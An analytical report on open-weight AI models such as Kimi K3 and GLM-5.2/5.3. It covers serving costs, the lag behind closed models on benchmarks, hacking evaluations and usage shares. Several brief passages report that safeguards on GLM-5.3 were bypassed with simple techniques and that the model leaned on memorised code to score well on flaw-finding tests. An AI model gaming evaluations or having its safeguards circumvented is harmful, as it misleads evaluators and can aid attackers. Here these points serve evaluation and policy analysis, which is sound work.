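| Use | Tokens per chip per second | Cost per million tokens at $8.25 per chip-hour | At a quarter of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, 16 chips | 7 | $311 | $78 |
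| One user, 8 chips | 14 | $165 | $41 |
| One user, 8 chips, with a draft model | 41 | $55 | $14 |
| Many users, highest throughput | 2,000 | $1.15 | $0.29 |

The dollar figures are rough because the newest chips may rent for more than the older ones behind the $8.25, but the ratio between rows doesn't depend on the rent. A lone user pays about 140 times as much per token as a fully loaded host, or nearly 50 times as much with a draft model. The real gap may be smaller, because the 2,000 figure may include tokens that users send as well as those the model writes, and reading a prompt costs less than writing an answer. vLLM's developers also have an incentive to publish their best result. Even if the gap were overstated tenfold, the host would still pay far less per token.

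Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens. A lone user with cheap chips and a draft model could therefore roughly match that price by keeping the machine busy day and night. Someone who used it for eight hours a day would pay three times as much per token. Yotta Labs (2026) says that running K3 on one's own cluster saves money only at sustained high volume, and advises most teams to buy K3 through the API and host smaller models themselves. Its advice to buy K3 through the API is more credible because the company would profit from customers who host their own models.

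### Conversations take memory too

A host also needs memory for each conversation. For every token it has read or written, a standard model stores some intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and every active user needs a separate one. Once the caches fill the memory left after loading the weights, the host can't add more users to the batch, however much processing power it has.

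Moonshot designed K3 to slow this growth. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from the team behind another serving program, explains that only 24 of the 93 layers use a conventional growing cache. The other 69 compress everything so far into a fixed-size summary, which the model overwrites as it goes. That suits very long conversations but makes it harder to reuse earlier work. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) sends the whole history again at each step, and the host wants to skip the part it has already processed. With a growing cache, the host can pick up from any point in the text, but with an overwritten summary it can do so only where it saved a copy. vLLM can save copies at intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens, and saves one at the end of each prompt. These copies take up memory, so the cost of a long conversation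 isn't really constant.

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) tests how many coding-agent sessions one server can handle. The firm recorded its own employees' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and replayed an hour of it against K3. The median session had 65 steps, and the median step had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. On a server with eight B300 GPUs, the memory left after loading the weights could hold 3.25 million tokens of conversation.

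SemiAnalysis then measured total output as it raised the number of simultaneous sessions. Output increased up to about eight sessions, then stopped rising because the sessions kept pushing each other's caches out of memory. The server should have found about 95% of each prompt in its cache, but it found less than 10%. At the median prompt length, it therefore had to process about 128,000 tokens at each step instead of 7,000, or 18 times as many.

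At the median length, 23 conversations should fit in 3.25 million tokens, so eight is fewer than one would expect. Some sessions were presumably much longer than the median, and the saved summaries also need room. For ordinary chats of 10,000 tokens, simple division gives room for around 300 users on the same machine. One server could therefore give a small company a private chatbot, or about eight programmers an agent each.

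Hosts can move part of the cache from the chips to the server's ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper. vLLM's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, includes a set-up for AMD chips that reserves 2.4 terabytes for this. The guide gives eight chips as the minimum but recommends several servers for "real production traffic".

### Why Moonshot recommends 64 chips

Moonshot recommends running K3 on "supernode configurations with 64 or more accelerators", which are clusters of chips connected by especially fast links. The company says inference becomes more efficient when more chips share such links.

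There are two main ways to divide a model among chips. The first is to split every layer, so that all the chips work on each token together. This gives a single user quick answers but, according to vLLM, limits the effective size of the cache and hence the total output. The second is to place whole experts on different chips. *GC-MoE K3* calculates that each chip holds 112 experts per layer when there are 8 chips, 56 when there are 16 and 28 when there are 32. With 64 chips, each would hold 14. Each chip would then store 23 gigabytes of expert weights, compared with 181 when there are 8 chips, leaving much of the rest of its memory free for conversations. Each expert also handles requests from the whole cluster, so the batches are large.

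Running K3 efficiently takes many chips with fast links between them. In each of the 92 expert layers, a token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to come back. Over an ordinary network, this slows every user's answers. The operator also needs enough customers to keep the chips busy. At $8.25 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost about $380,000 a month.

Eight chips are enough to run K3 independently, but running it economically at scale takes the 64-chip cluster. The compute argument is right about economical operation at scale, though companies other than the largest can still host K3. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a host outside Moonshot's partner programme began serving the model on the day of release, using the public download and free software. Sixty-four chips is also far fewer than companies use to train frontier models.

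The software isn't tied to one chip maker either, which matters to operators who can't buy from Nvidia. vLLM supported AMD's chips at launch, and its guide links to a version of K3 for Huawei's Ascend chips.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) draws a much more optimistic conclusion from the economics of open weights. He argues that inference costs are approaching zero and open models have reached the frontier, so any government that holds the weights controls the capability on its own terms. He has a point about control, since no vendor can take the weights back, but he doesn't distinguish the cost of generating one more token from the cost of the hardware needed to generate any. The price of a token can keep falling on a busy 64-chip cluster while the smallest machine that can load the model gets more expensive, and that machine did get bigger between K2 and K3. Grogan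 also writes that inference becomes the main continuing cost once the weights are free, which is close to what Amodei said.

### Running models at home

Most people who run models on their own computers don't try to run anything like K3. Even compressed to one bit per weight, which would probably ruin it, K3 would take up 350 gigabytes. A user could keep the experts on a disk and load them as the router selects them. Each token needs about 26 gigabytes of expert weights, and a good consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about an hour on a computer with enough memory to hold the other 110 gigabytes.

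Smaller models can run on cheaper hardware. When Meta released the first LLaMA models in early 2023, its own code was written for Nvidia GPUs, and a sufficiently powerful one cost about $1,600. The programmer Georgi Gerganov then wrote llama.cpp, a free program that runs the models on an ordinary processor. It stores the weights at lower precision. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on many tests at about a tenth of the size, so performance that was at the frontier in mid-2020 reached home computers in under three years. Microsoft's phi-3-mini, which can run on a phone and scored close to GPT-3.5, came out about a year and a half after the first ChatGPT.

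These two cases suggest that a fixed level of capability reaches ordinary hardware fairly soon. They don't show that home users are catching up with the frontier, because the best models improved in the meantime. They also rest on benchmark scores, and a small model can score well on short questions but still fail at long tasks. These limitations hardly matter to people who want a private assistant to summarise documents or draft letters.

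Local inference has its own dependencies. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) examined who builds llama.cpp, the software that popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on. (Widder was also one of the three critics who argued in *Nature* that open AI leaves power concentrated.) They collected all 7,681 changes the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026, sorted them by the part of the program each altered, and identified contributors' employers where they could.

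Individual volunteers made about 65% of the changes in the first quarters and about 30% by 2026, when companies and the core team made the rest. Among the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the typical model developer had contributed none, and model developers accounted for 6.7% of the work overall. A company can therefore publish weights and leave others to make them usable on a home computer.

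Chip makers did more, mostly for their own benefit. Nvidia's engineers made about half of the recent changes to llama.cpp's support for Vulkan, a standard meant to work on any company's graphics chips. One of these added support for a feature that only Nvidia's hardware has. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads mainly wrote thin layers of code that let their chips use software written for Nvidia's.

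Hugging Face is the clearest case of centralisation. In February 2026 it hired Gerganov and his core team, so the main repository for open models now employs the people who maintain the main program for running them. Hugging Face engineers had already extended that program with a script that converts models from the company's format and a feature that downloads them directly from its site. Lee and colleagues conclude that local inference lets more people run models but shifts control to chip makers, core maintainers and the company that distributes the files.

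This influence is real but much weaker than an API provider's. Accepted changes measure programmers' effort and don't directly show how much users depend on any company. llama.cpp's licence lets anybody copy and modify it, so dissatisfied users could start their own version if they found people to maintain it. Most importantly, someone who already has the program and a set of weights on disk can keep using them whatever Hugging Face or Nvidia decides. They could lose timely support for new models and chips, which could leave them well behind over several years.

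### Same weights, different results

More hardware lets an operator serve more people or pay less per token. It can also improve the results from the same model. K3 reasons at length before it answers, and its users can set the effort to low, high or max. All the scores in Moonshot's tables come from the max setting. vLLM's developers warn that when K3 scores badly on a test, it is usually because the answer was cut off before the model had finished, not because the answer was wrong. Someone who can't afford to run K3's full reasoning in effect has a weaker model than the one in the tables.

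*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that Moonshot describes two ways to scale a model. One is to use more compute before release, on size and data, and the other is to use more afterwards, on longer reasoning and longer agent runs. Grogan makes the same observation and adds that a smaller model with enough inference compute can beat a larger one on reasoning tasks. This could help owners of smaller models compete, but only if they have enough chips to supply that compute.

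In Moonshot's demonstrations, K3 worked for 48 hours without a break to design a small chip, and used more than 20 agents in parallel to analyse a catalogue of gravitational waves. These are the company's own showcases, so they provide little evidence of how often such runs succeed. The gravitational-wave analysis would overload the single server in SemiAnalysis's experiment if each agent's session were as heavy as the recorded ones.

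Running many attempts in parallel can matter even more than running long ones. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This helps when somebody can reliably recognise a correct solution, as a proof checker or a good set of software tests can. An organisation with one server can run eight agents at a time, while one with a hundred such servers can run 800.

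| Chance of success per attempt | One server, 8 attempts | 100 servers, 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 8% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 55% |

On the easiest of these problems, the larger organisation gains little. On a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries, the larger organisation almost always succeeds and the smaller one almost always fails, although both use the same weights. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts help less than this comparison suggests. And many tasks, such as judging whether a business plan is sound, have no reliable checker, so making 800 attempts mainly adds to what someone has to read.

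The smaller organisation can also make up for having fewer chips by taking longer. If each attempt takes two hours, as one of Moonshot's astrophysics projects did with K3, a single server can complete 800 attempts in about eight days. At 48 hours each, it would need 200 days. A research group might accept the eight-day wait, but a company defending its network from an attacker with a hundred servers couldn't accept either. Pilz and colleagues expect that in this sort of direct competition, the side with a small advantage will get most of the reward.

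The other option is to pay a host to run the extra attempts. At Moonshot's prices, a session like the median one in SemiAnalysis's recordings would cost roughly $4.50, so 800 would cost about $3,600. A laboratory that could never buy 800 chips can easily afford that. It then depends on a host again, although published weights let it choose among several, and the hosts need spare capacity. After K3's launch, while Moonshot was still the only company that could run the model, it ran short of compute and had to pause new subscriptions.

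## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in tests

Running a model independently is worth paying for only if the model is good enough for the work. Several groups have therefore measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Their estimates for 2026 range from a little over three months to about seven. Much of the spread comes from which tests they used and what they counted as matching a closed model.

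### General capability

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. It put the average for January to May 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points.

For each day in that period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score. It then looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. A model's score depends partly on which benchmarks it was tested on, so Epoch resampled the results many times and recalculated the index each time. Epoch counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

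That definition is generous, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up even if it scores lower in 90% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored over 153 on 18 November 2025, so under the stricter rule K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears.

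The 8-point gap also suggests a lag of more than four months. The top score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, an 8-point gain takes about seven months.

Other general measures give similarly conflicting results, even for a single model. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) used another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model on the index at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored nine points higher.

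The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, puts the same model about six months behind in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty on one scale, where a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2 was level on this scale with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used other organisations' data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

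Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months is based on data from the research organisation METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete with 50% success. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. Mozilla fitted trend lines to this data, in which Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, manages tasks of about 12 hours. Mozilla's ratio of 1.74 between closed and open-weight models would put the best open-weight model at about seven hours. It concludes that both kinds of model can do tasks under eight hours and that neither can do tasks over twelve. This oversimplifies, because a model at its 50% limit fails half the time, and closed developers have released stronger models since February.

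The fit also shows task length doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Nothing in Epoch's results suggests this will happen, so the 4.4-month lag is better as a description of the recent past than as a forecast.

### Hacking ability

Governments have tested models' hacking ability with particular care, because the lag gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can download a similar model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding software flaws and breaking ciphers, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models four months older, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

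AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The published range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks.

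The lag was still shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. The institute warned against using the result to draw conclusions about other abilities or to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

An open-weight model soon made at least part of that jump. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model and favours stricter rules, but GLM-5.3 also did well in tests by the security company Irregular. It completed three of 13 attack scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight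 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on a hacking-only version of Epoch's index. Six to seven months before August is January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but less well.

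Two more estimates fall in the same range. The news site The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found that open-weight models trail closed ones by 5.7 months in the length of task they can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, gives a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photos of IKEA furniture being assembled.

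| Test | Open-weight model or period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| ECI, a match within the margin of error | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| ECI, a higher score outright | January to May 2026 | 6 | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| CAISI's own mix of tests | GLM-5.2 | about 6 | CAISI |
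| Length of tasks | trend, published September 2026 | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 / V4-Pro | 4 / 5 | AISI |
| Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 | AISI |
| Length of hacking tasks | early 2026 | 5.7 | The Decoder |
| Hacking version of ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Barry |

### What a few months are worth

Suppose the length of task that the best closed models can complete doubles every four months. An open-weight model that trails them by four months can then complete tasks half as long, and one that trails by seven months can complete tasks about 30% as long. If the best closed models can complete eight-hour tasks, the limit for open-weight models is four hours with the shorter lag and about two and a half hours with the longer one.

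If the lag stays constant, so does this ratio, but the difference in hours grows. After a year of such doublings, closed models would manage 64 hours and open-weight models, still four months behind, would manage 32.

Someone who wants contracts summarised or a small program written won't notice the lag, because both open and closed models have long been able to do this. A researcher who needs an open model for an eight-hour task has to wait four months longer. A company that uses open models while its rivals use the best closed ones is worse off, because by the time it can delegate eight hours of work, its rivals can delegate sixteen.

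RedMonk, an analyst firm that follows software developers, argues in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* that most users need a model that is capable enough, rather than one that matches the best closed models. It sets that level at the closed models of November 2025, which made AI far more useful for programming, and judges that open-weight models passed it in 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) likewise think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Both judgements support the open letter signatories' view that open-weight models are good enough for most work.

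### Which scores to believe

How Kimi K3 compares with closed models depends heavily on the test. Moonshot launched K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, K3 scored 88.3 against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mozilla. It also came first in a contest where developers compare website code without knowing which model wrote it.

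K3 did less well when experts graded professional work, trailing Fable 5 by 92 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Mozilla notes that vendors ran most of these tests themselves. RedMonk points to the Vals Index, a set of more practical agent tasks, where K3 came tenth.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights were released. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average for the leading American models.

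| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench (41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes call these results preliminary, and they estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with near-parity on Terminal-Bench unless K3's abilities are very uneven.

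One possible reason is that developers tune their models to public benchmarks. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, since their models tend to do worse on private tests. For example, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language.

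| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | yes | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | yes | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | no | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
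| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | yes | 21.4 | not tested | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap is also wide on ExploitBench, a public test. The mathematics and science tests are so easy for current models that none can score far above the others. Harder and longer tasks leave more room for differences, and an index that averages all these tests will make the gap look small.

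Models can also score higher by remembering code from their training. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security reports that in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered. Sometimes the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this is more a reason to doubt test scores in general than to doubt the measured gap between open and closed models.

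Some errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. AISI made no special effort to get their best performance, and CAISI found that mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when it left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

The measured gap also depends on which closed model is tested. Closed laboratories don't always release their strongest systems, so a comparison with public models understates their lead. But the British and American institutes switched off part of the closed models' safeguards for their capability tests. A closed model will mostly refuse an ordinary customer who asks for help with an attack, whereas Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. A downloadable model may therefore give the public more help with attacks than a stronger closed one does.

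Finally, users need enough hardware to get the performance that an open-weight model shows in tests. CAISI rented some of Nvidia's best data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. Mozilla finds that the best model for a single GPU scores 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, while the best open-weight model of any size scores three points below. For a user with one GPU, limited hardware therefore accounts for much more of the gap than closed weights do. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models for consumer GPUs match the frontier within a year, which is much longer than the lag for open-weight models in general.

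Test results also depend on how many tokens a model can use per task. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of hacking task it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, The Decoder reports. Lyptus estimates that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times as many tokens had the same effect as about ten months of progress, nearly twice the lag Lyptus found for open-weight models. This result covers only one closed model on one kind of task. If it holds more widely, an organisation with an open-weight model and plenty of chips could outperform one with a better model and few chips, much as the compute argument implies.

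### Learning from closed models

The lag might also be short because open-weight developers learn from closed models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This costs far less than discovering the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely distill their own models, and RedMonk gives the example of Google's Gemma, which learned from the larger Gemini. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service, and it is unclear whether it also infringes copyright.

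Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's best answers, according to The Decoder. He also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips that fall under American export controls. RedMonk calls the American accusations of distillation unsubstantiated. To check the claim about K3's training, an outsider would need Moonshot's training data or Anthropic's records of who queried Fable.

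According to The Decoder, K3's weak hacking scores give the accusation some support. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so a model that learned mainly from Claude's answers would pick up programming and general knowledge but little about exploits. The simpler explanation that Moonshot didn't train K3 much for hacking would also account for the scores. Fable 5 came out in June, just weeks before K3, so any distillation from it probably affected only the last stages of K3's training.

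Training compute gives a rough idea of how much help open-weight developers might be getting. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about eleven times as many for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, which is within the margin of error. If better methods halved the compute needed every nine months, the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, an elevenfold saving would take more than two and a half years.

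If the estimates are right, distillation may have made up the difference. Published research, faster progress in language models than in image recognition, or tuning to the benchmarks in the index could also have done so. Nobody has publicly shown how much each contributed, so Amodei's claim that distillation can bring Chinese developers close to the frontier is possible but unproven.

How fast open-weight models would improve if every closed service shut down also depends on how much distillation contributes to their progress. The more it contributes, the more their developers would slow down without stronger models to learn from. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that they can make progress without distillation, since the model is good at hacking even though the leading closed services try to block the answers Z.ai would have had to copy.

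A competitor can distil only from a model it can query, so a developer that restricts its best model to selected customers also keeps other competitors from distilling it. Open-weight models could then fall further behind even if their developers worked as hard as before.

### Who supplies the open models

The strongest open-weight models come from a few companies. The Chinese developers Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen) stand out in the tests above and in RedMonk's survey. RedMonk names Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, and Nvidia's Nemotron as rare exceptions to China's lead among the largest and best models of 2026. OpenAI, Google and IBM have also published weights, but mostly for smaller models that are easier to run locally.

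When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. If one of these competitors stopped publishing its weights, the others could soon release comparable models.

Losing all four would be more serious. On Epoch AI's index, K2.6 was about 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the spring of 2026. The gap would have been nearly 19 points if the best open-weight model available had been OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025.

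These companies can withhold the weights of future models or restrict their use. Meta, which once led open-weight development with Llama, kept Muse Spark closed. Moonshot put K3 under a more restrictive licence than K2, and Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest Qwen model. Developers also choose when to publish weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after a model's launch, while American developers have often taken 100 days or more.

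It is unclear who will keep paying for models that anyone can download. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said that if he had spent billions building a model, he "wouldn't give it away". Nvidia can recover the cost by selling chips and Alibaba by renting out machines, but Moonshot and DeepSeek have no comparable business. RedMonk reports that the Chinese state helps subsidise all four leading developers, partly through an $8 billion fund. The supply of the best open-weight models is therefore vulnerable to one government's decisions. If it told the four companies to stop publishing their models, the lag between open and closed models would grow by a month every month until a developer elsewhere released a better open-weight model.

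## Who uses open and closed models, and at what price

Nobody has a complete count of who uses which models. Developers of closed models publish only scattered figures about their customers, and a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines need not report it to anyone. Most public evidence comes from routing platforms, which give software developers one connection to hundreds of models from different companies. On two of these platforms, Vercel's AI Gateway and OpenRouter, open-weight models went from a minority of tokens to a clear majority in 2026. Closed models still accounted for most of the spending on Vercel's platform.

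### Tokens and money on Vercel's gateway

Vercel helps developers build and run web applications, and its gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June and 36% in July. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* gives Vercel's figure for August, and Banyan Hill's investment newsletter piece *Chart of the Week* gives Vercel's figures for the end of 2025 and for September.

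| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price per token relative to closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | – | – |
| June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | about a tenth or less |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | about a sixth |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% | about an eighth |
| September 2026 | over 71% | about 23% | about an eighth |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In September, open-weight models accounted for 23% of spending and 71% of tokens, while closed models accounted for 77% of spending and 29% of tokens. Dividing 23/71 by 77/29 gives about 0.12, so the average price per token for open-weight models was about an eighth of that for closed models.

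These shares are approximate. TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (2026) gives 10% for December and 13% for April, perhaps because Vercel revises earlier months. In the edition covering July, Vercel counted only four developers as open-weight (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so it left out models from Alibaba, Nvidia and others. It also valued every request at the developer's list price, which ignores negotiated discounts.

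The growth began with very cheap models. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index June 2026* (2026), DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from less than 1% in April to 17% in May. By July it had reached a quarter. DeepSeek's V4 Flash model cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token. Much of the new volume came from consumer products such as personal assistants, where DeepSeek mainly displaced Google. The new volume brought in very little money.

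Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and they account for the whole rise in open-weight spending in July. Vercel considers them the first open-weight models to take over a meaningful share of work from closed models. By the end of July, the average request to K3 was as heavy as one to Claude Opus 4.8. Customers were therefore paying to use open-weight models for demanding agent work, though Anthropic still received more than 80% of their spending on coding agents.

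Anthropic received at least 61% of spending on the gateway every month from December to August. Its share has since fallen to about 32%, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*, which covers a later edition of the index. OpenAI's share rose from about 9% in December to nearly 15% in that edition, so open-weight developers didn't gain all of the share that Anthropic lost.

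Token shares are a poor guide to the number of customers. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that roughly one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June, when such models handled 29% of tokens. None of the ten models that Vercel (2026) lists as used by the most teams between mid-August and mid-November comes from the four open-weight developers in its July count. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 15.8% of teams. Users of open-weight models may be spread across so many models that none makes the list. But a fairly small number of heavy users probably produces much of the open-weight volume, since one application that sorts millions of documents overnight can use more tokens than thousands of small customers.

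### OpenRouter, and who is missing

OpenRouter, which sells the same kind of access, published a study of 100 trillion tokens with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in late 2025. Shah (2025), in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, reports that closed models accounted for about 70% of use. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of weekly tokens over the year, rising from 1.2% in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30%.

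By mid-2026, open-weight models also led in usage. Tunguz (2026) found in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that they accounted for 69.1% of the tokens OpenRouter attributed to named models in one week. Mozilla counts eight open-weight models among the ten busiest in August, seven of them Chinese. DeepSeek also ended Google's 51-week run as the developer with the most requests.

Spending on OpenRouter probably follows the same pattern as on Vercel's gateway. Begeek's *Anthropic garde la main sur l'argent de l'IA* reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash handles 5.3 trillion tokens a week at an average of a few euro cents per million, and Opus 4.8 just over 2 trillion at about one euro per million. If V4 Flash costs five cents per million, customers spend about €265,000 a week on it and about €2 million on Opus.

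Both platforms attract developers who want to switch between models. On Vercel's gateway, developers can switch by changing one line of code, and high-volume customers use more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. Clubic reports that three-quarters of teams using a model move to another within a month of its peak.

These figures exclude people who pay for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or through a cloud provider. Cadena 3's *Jev se convierte en el modelo de IA más adoptado de Vercel* (2026) warns that Vercel's data may therefore understate use of the large labs' models. The platforms also can't measure use of models that companies run on their own servers. Their data is good evidence of what developers choose when switching models takes almost no effort, but 71% is not an estimate of the open-weight share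 of all AI use.

The amount of work done per token also varies. K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor K2.5. Some of that increase reflects longer tasks, but a model that reasons at greater length also gains token share even if it accomplishes no more.

### Economic studies of the same market

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter's data before open-weight models took the lead. It found that use of a new model rises quickly and settles within weeks. Some releases took customers from existing models, while others mainly brought in new use. Many applications used several models at once. K3 seems to have brought in use that was new to Moonshot, because the company's older models lost little volume on Vercel's gateway when K3 arrived.

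Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared the prices, benchmark scores and use of models on OpenRouter. Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens, although they cost six times as much as open models on average. Nagle and Yue calculated that the average price would fall by more than 70% if customers switched from closed models to cheaper open-weight models wherever these scored better. If the whole market behaved like OpenRouter, switching would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025.

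That sum probably overestimates the waste. It treats benchmark scores as a full measure of quality, but open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. It also extrapolates from OpenRouter's customers to companies with quite different needs. But Nagle and Yue were right that open-weight models had a lot of room to grow. Much of the shift they described took place on the routing platforms within a year.

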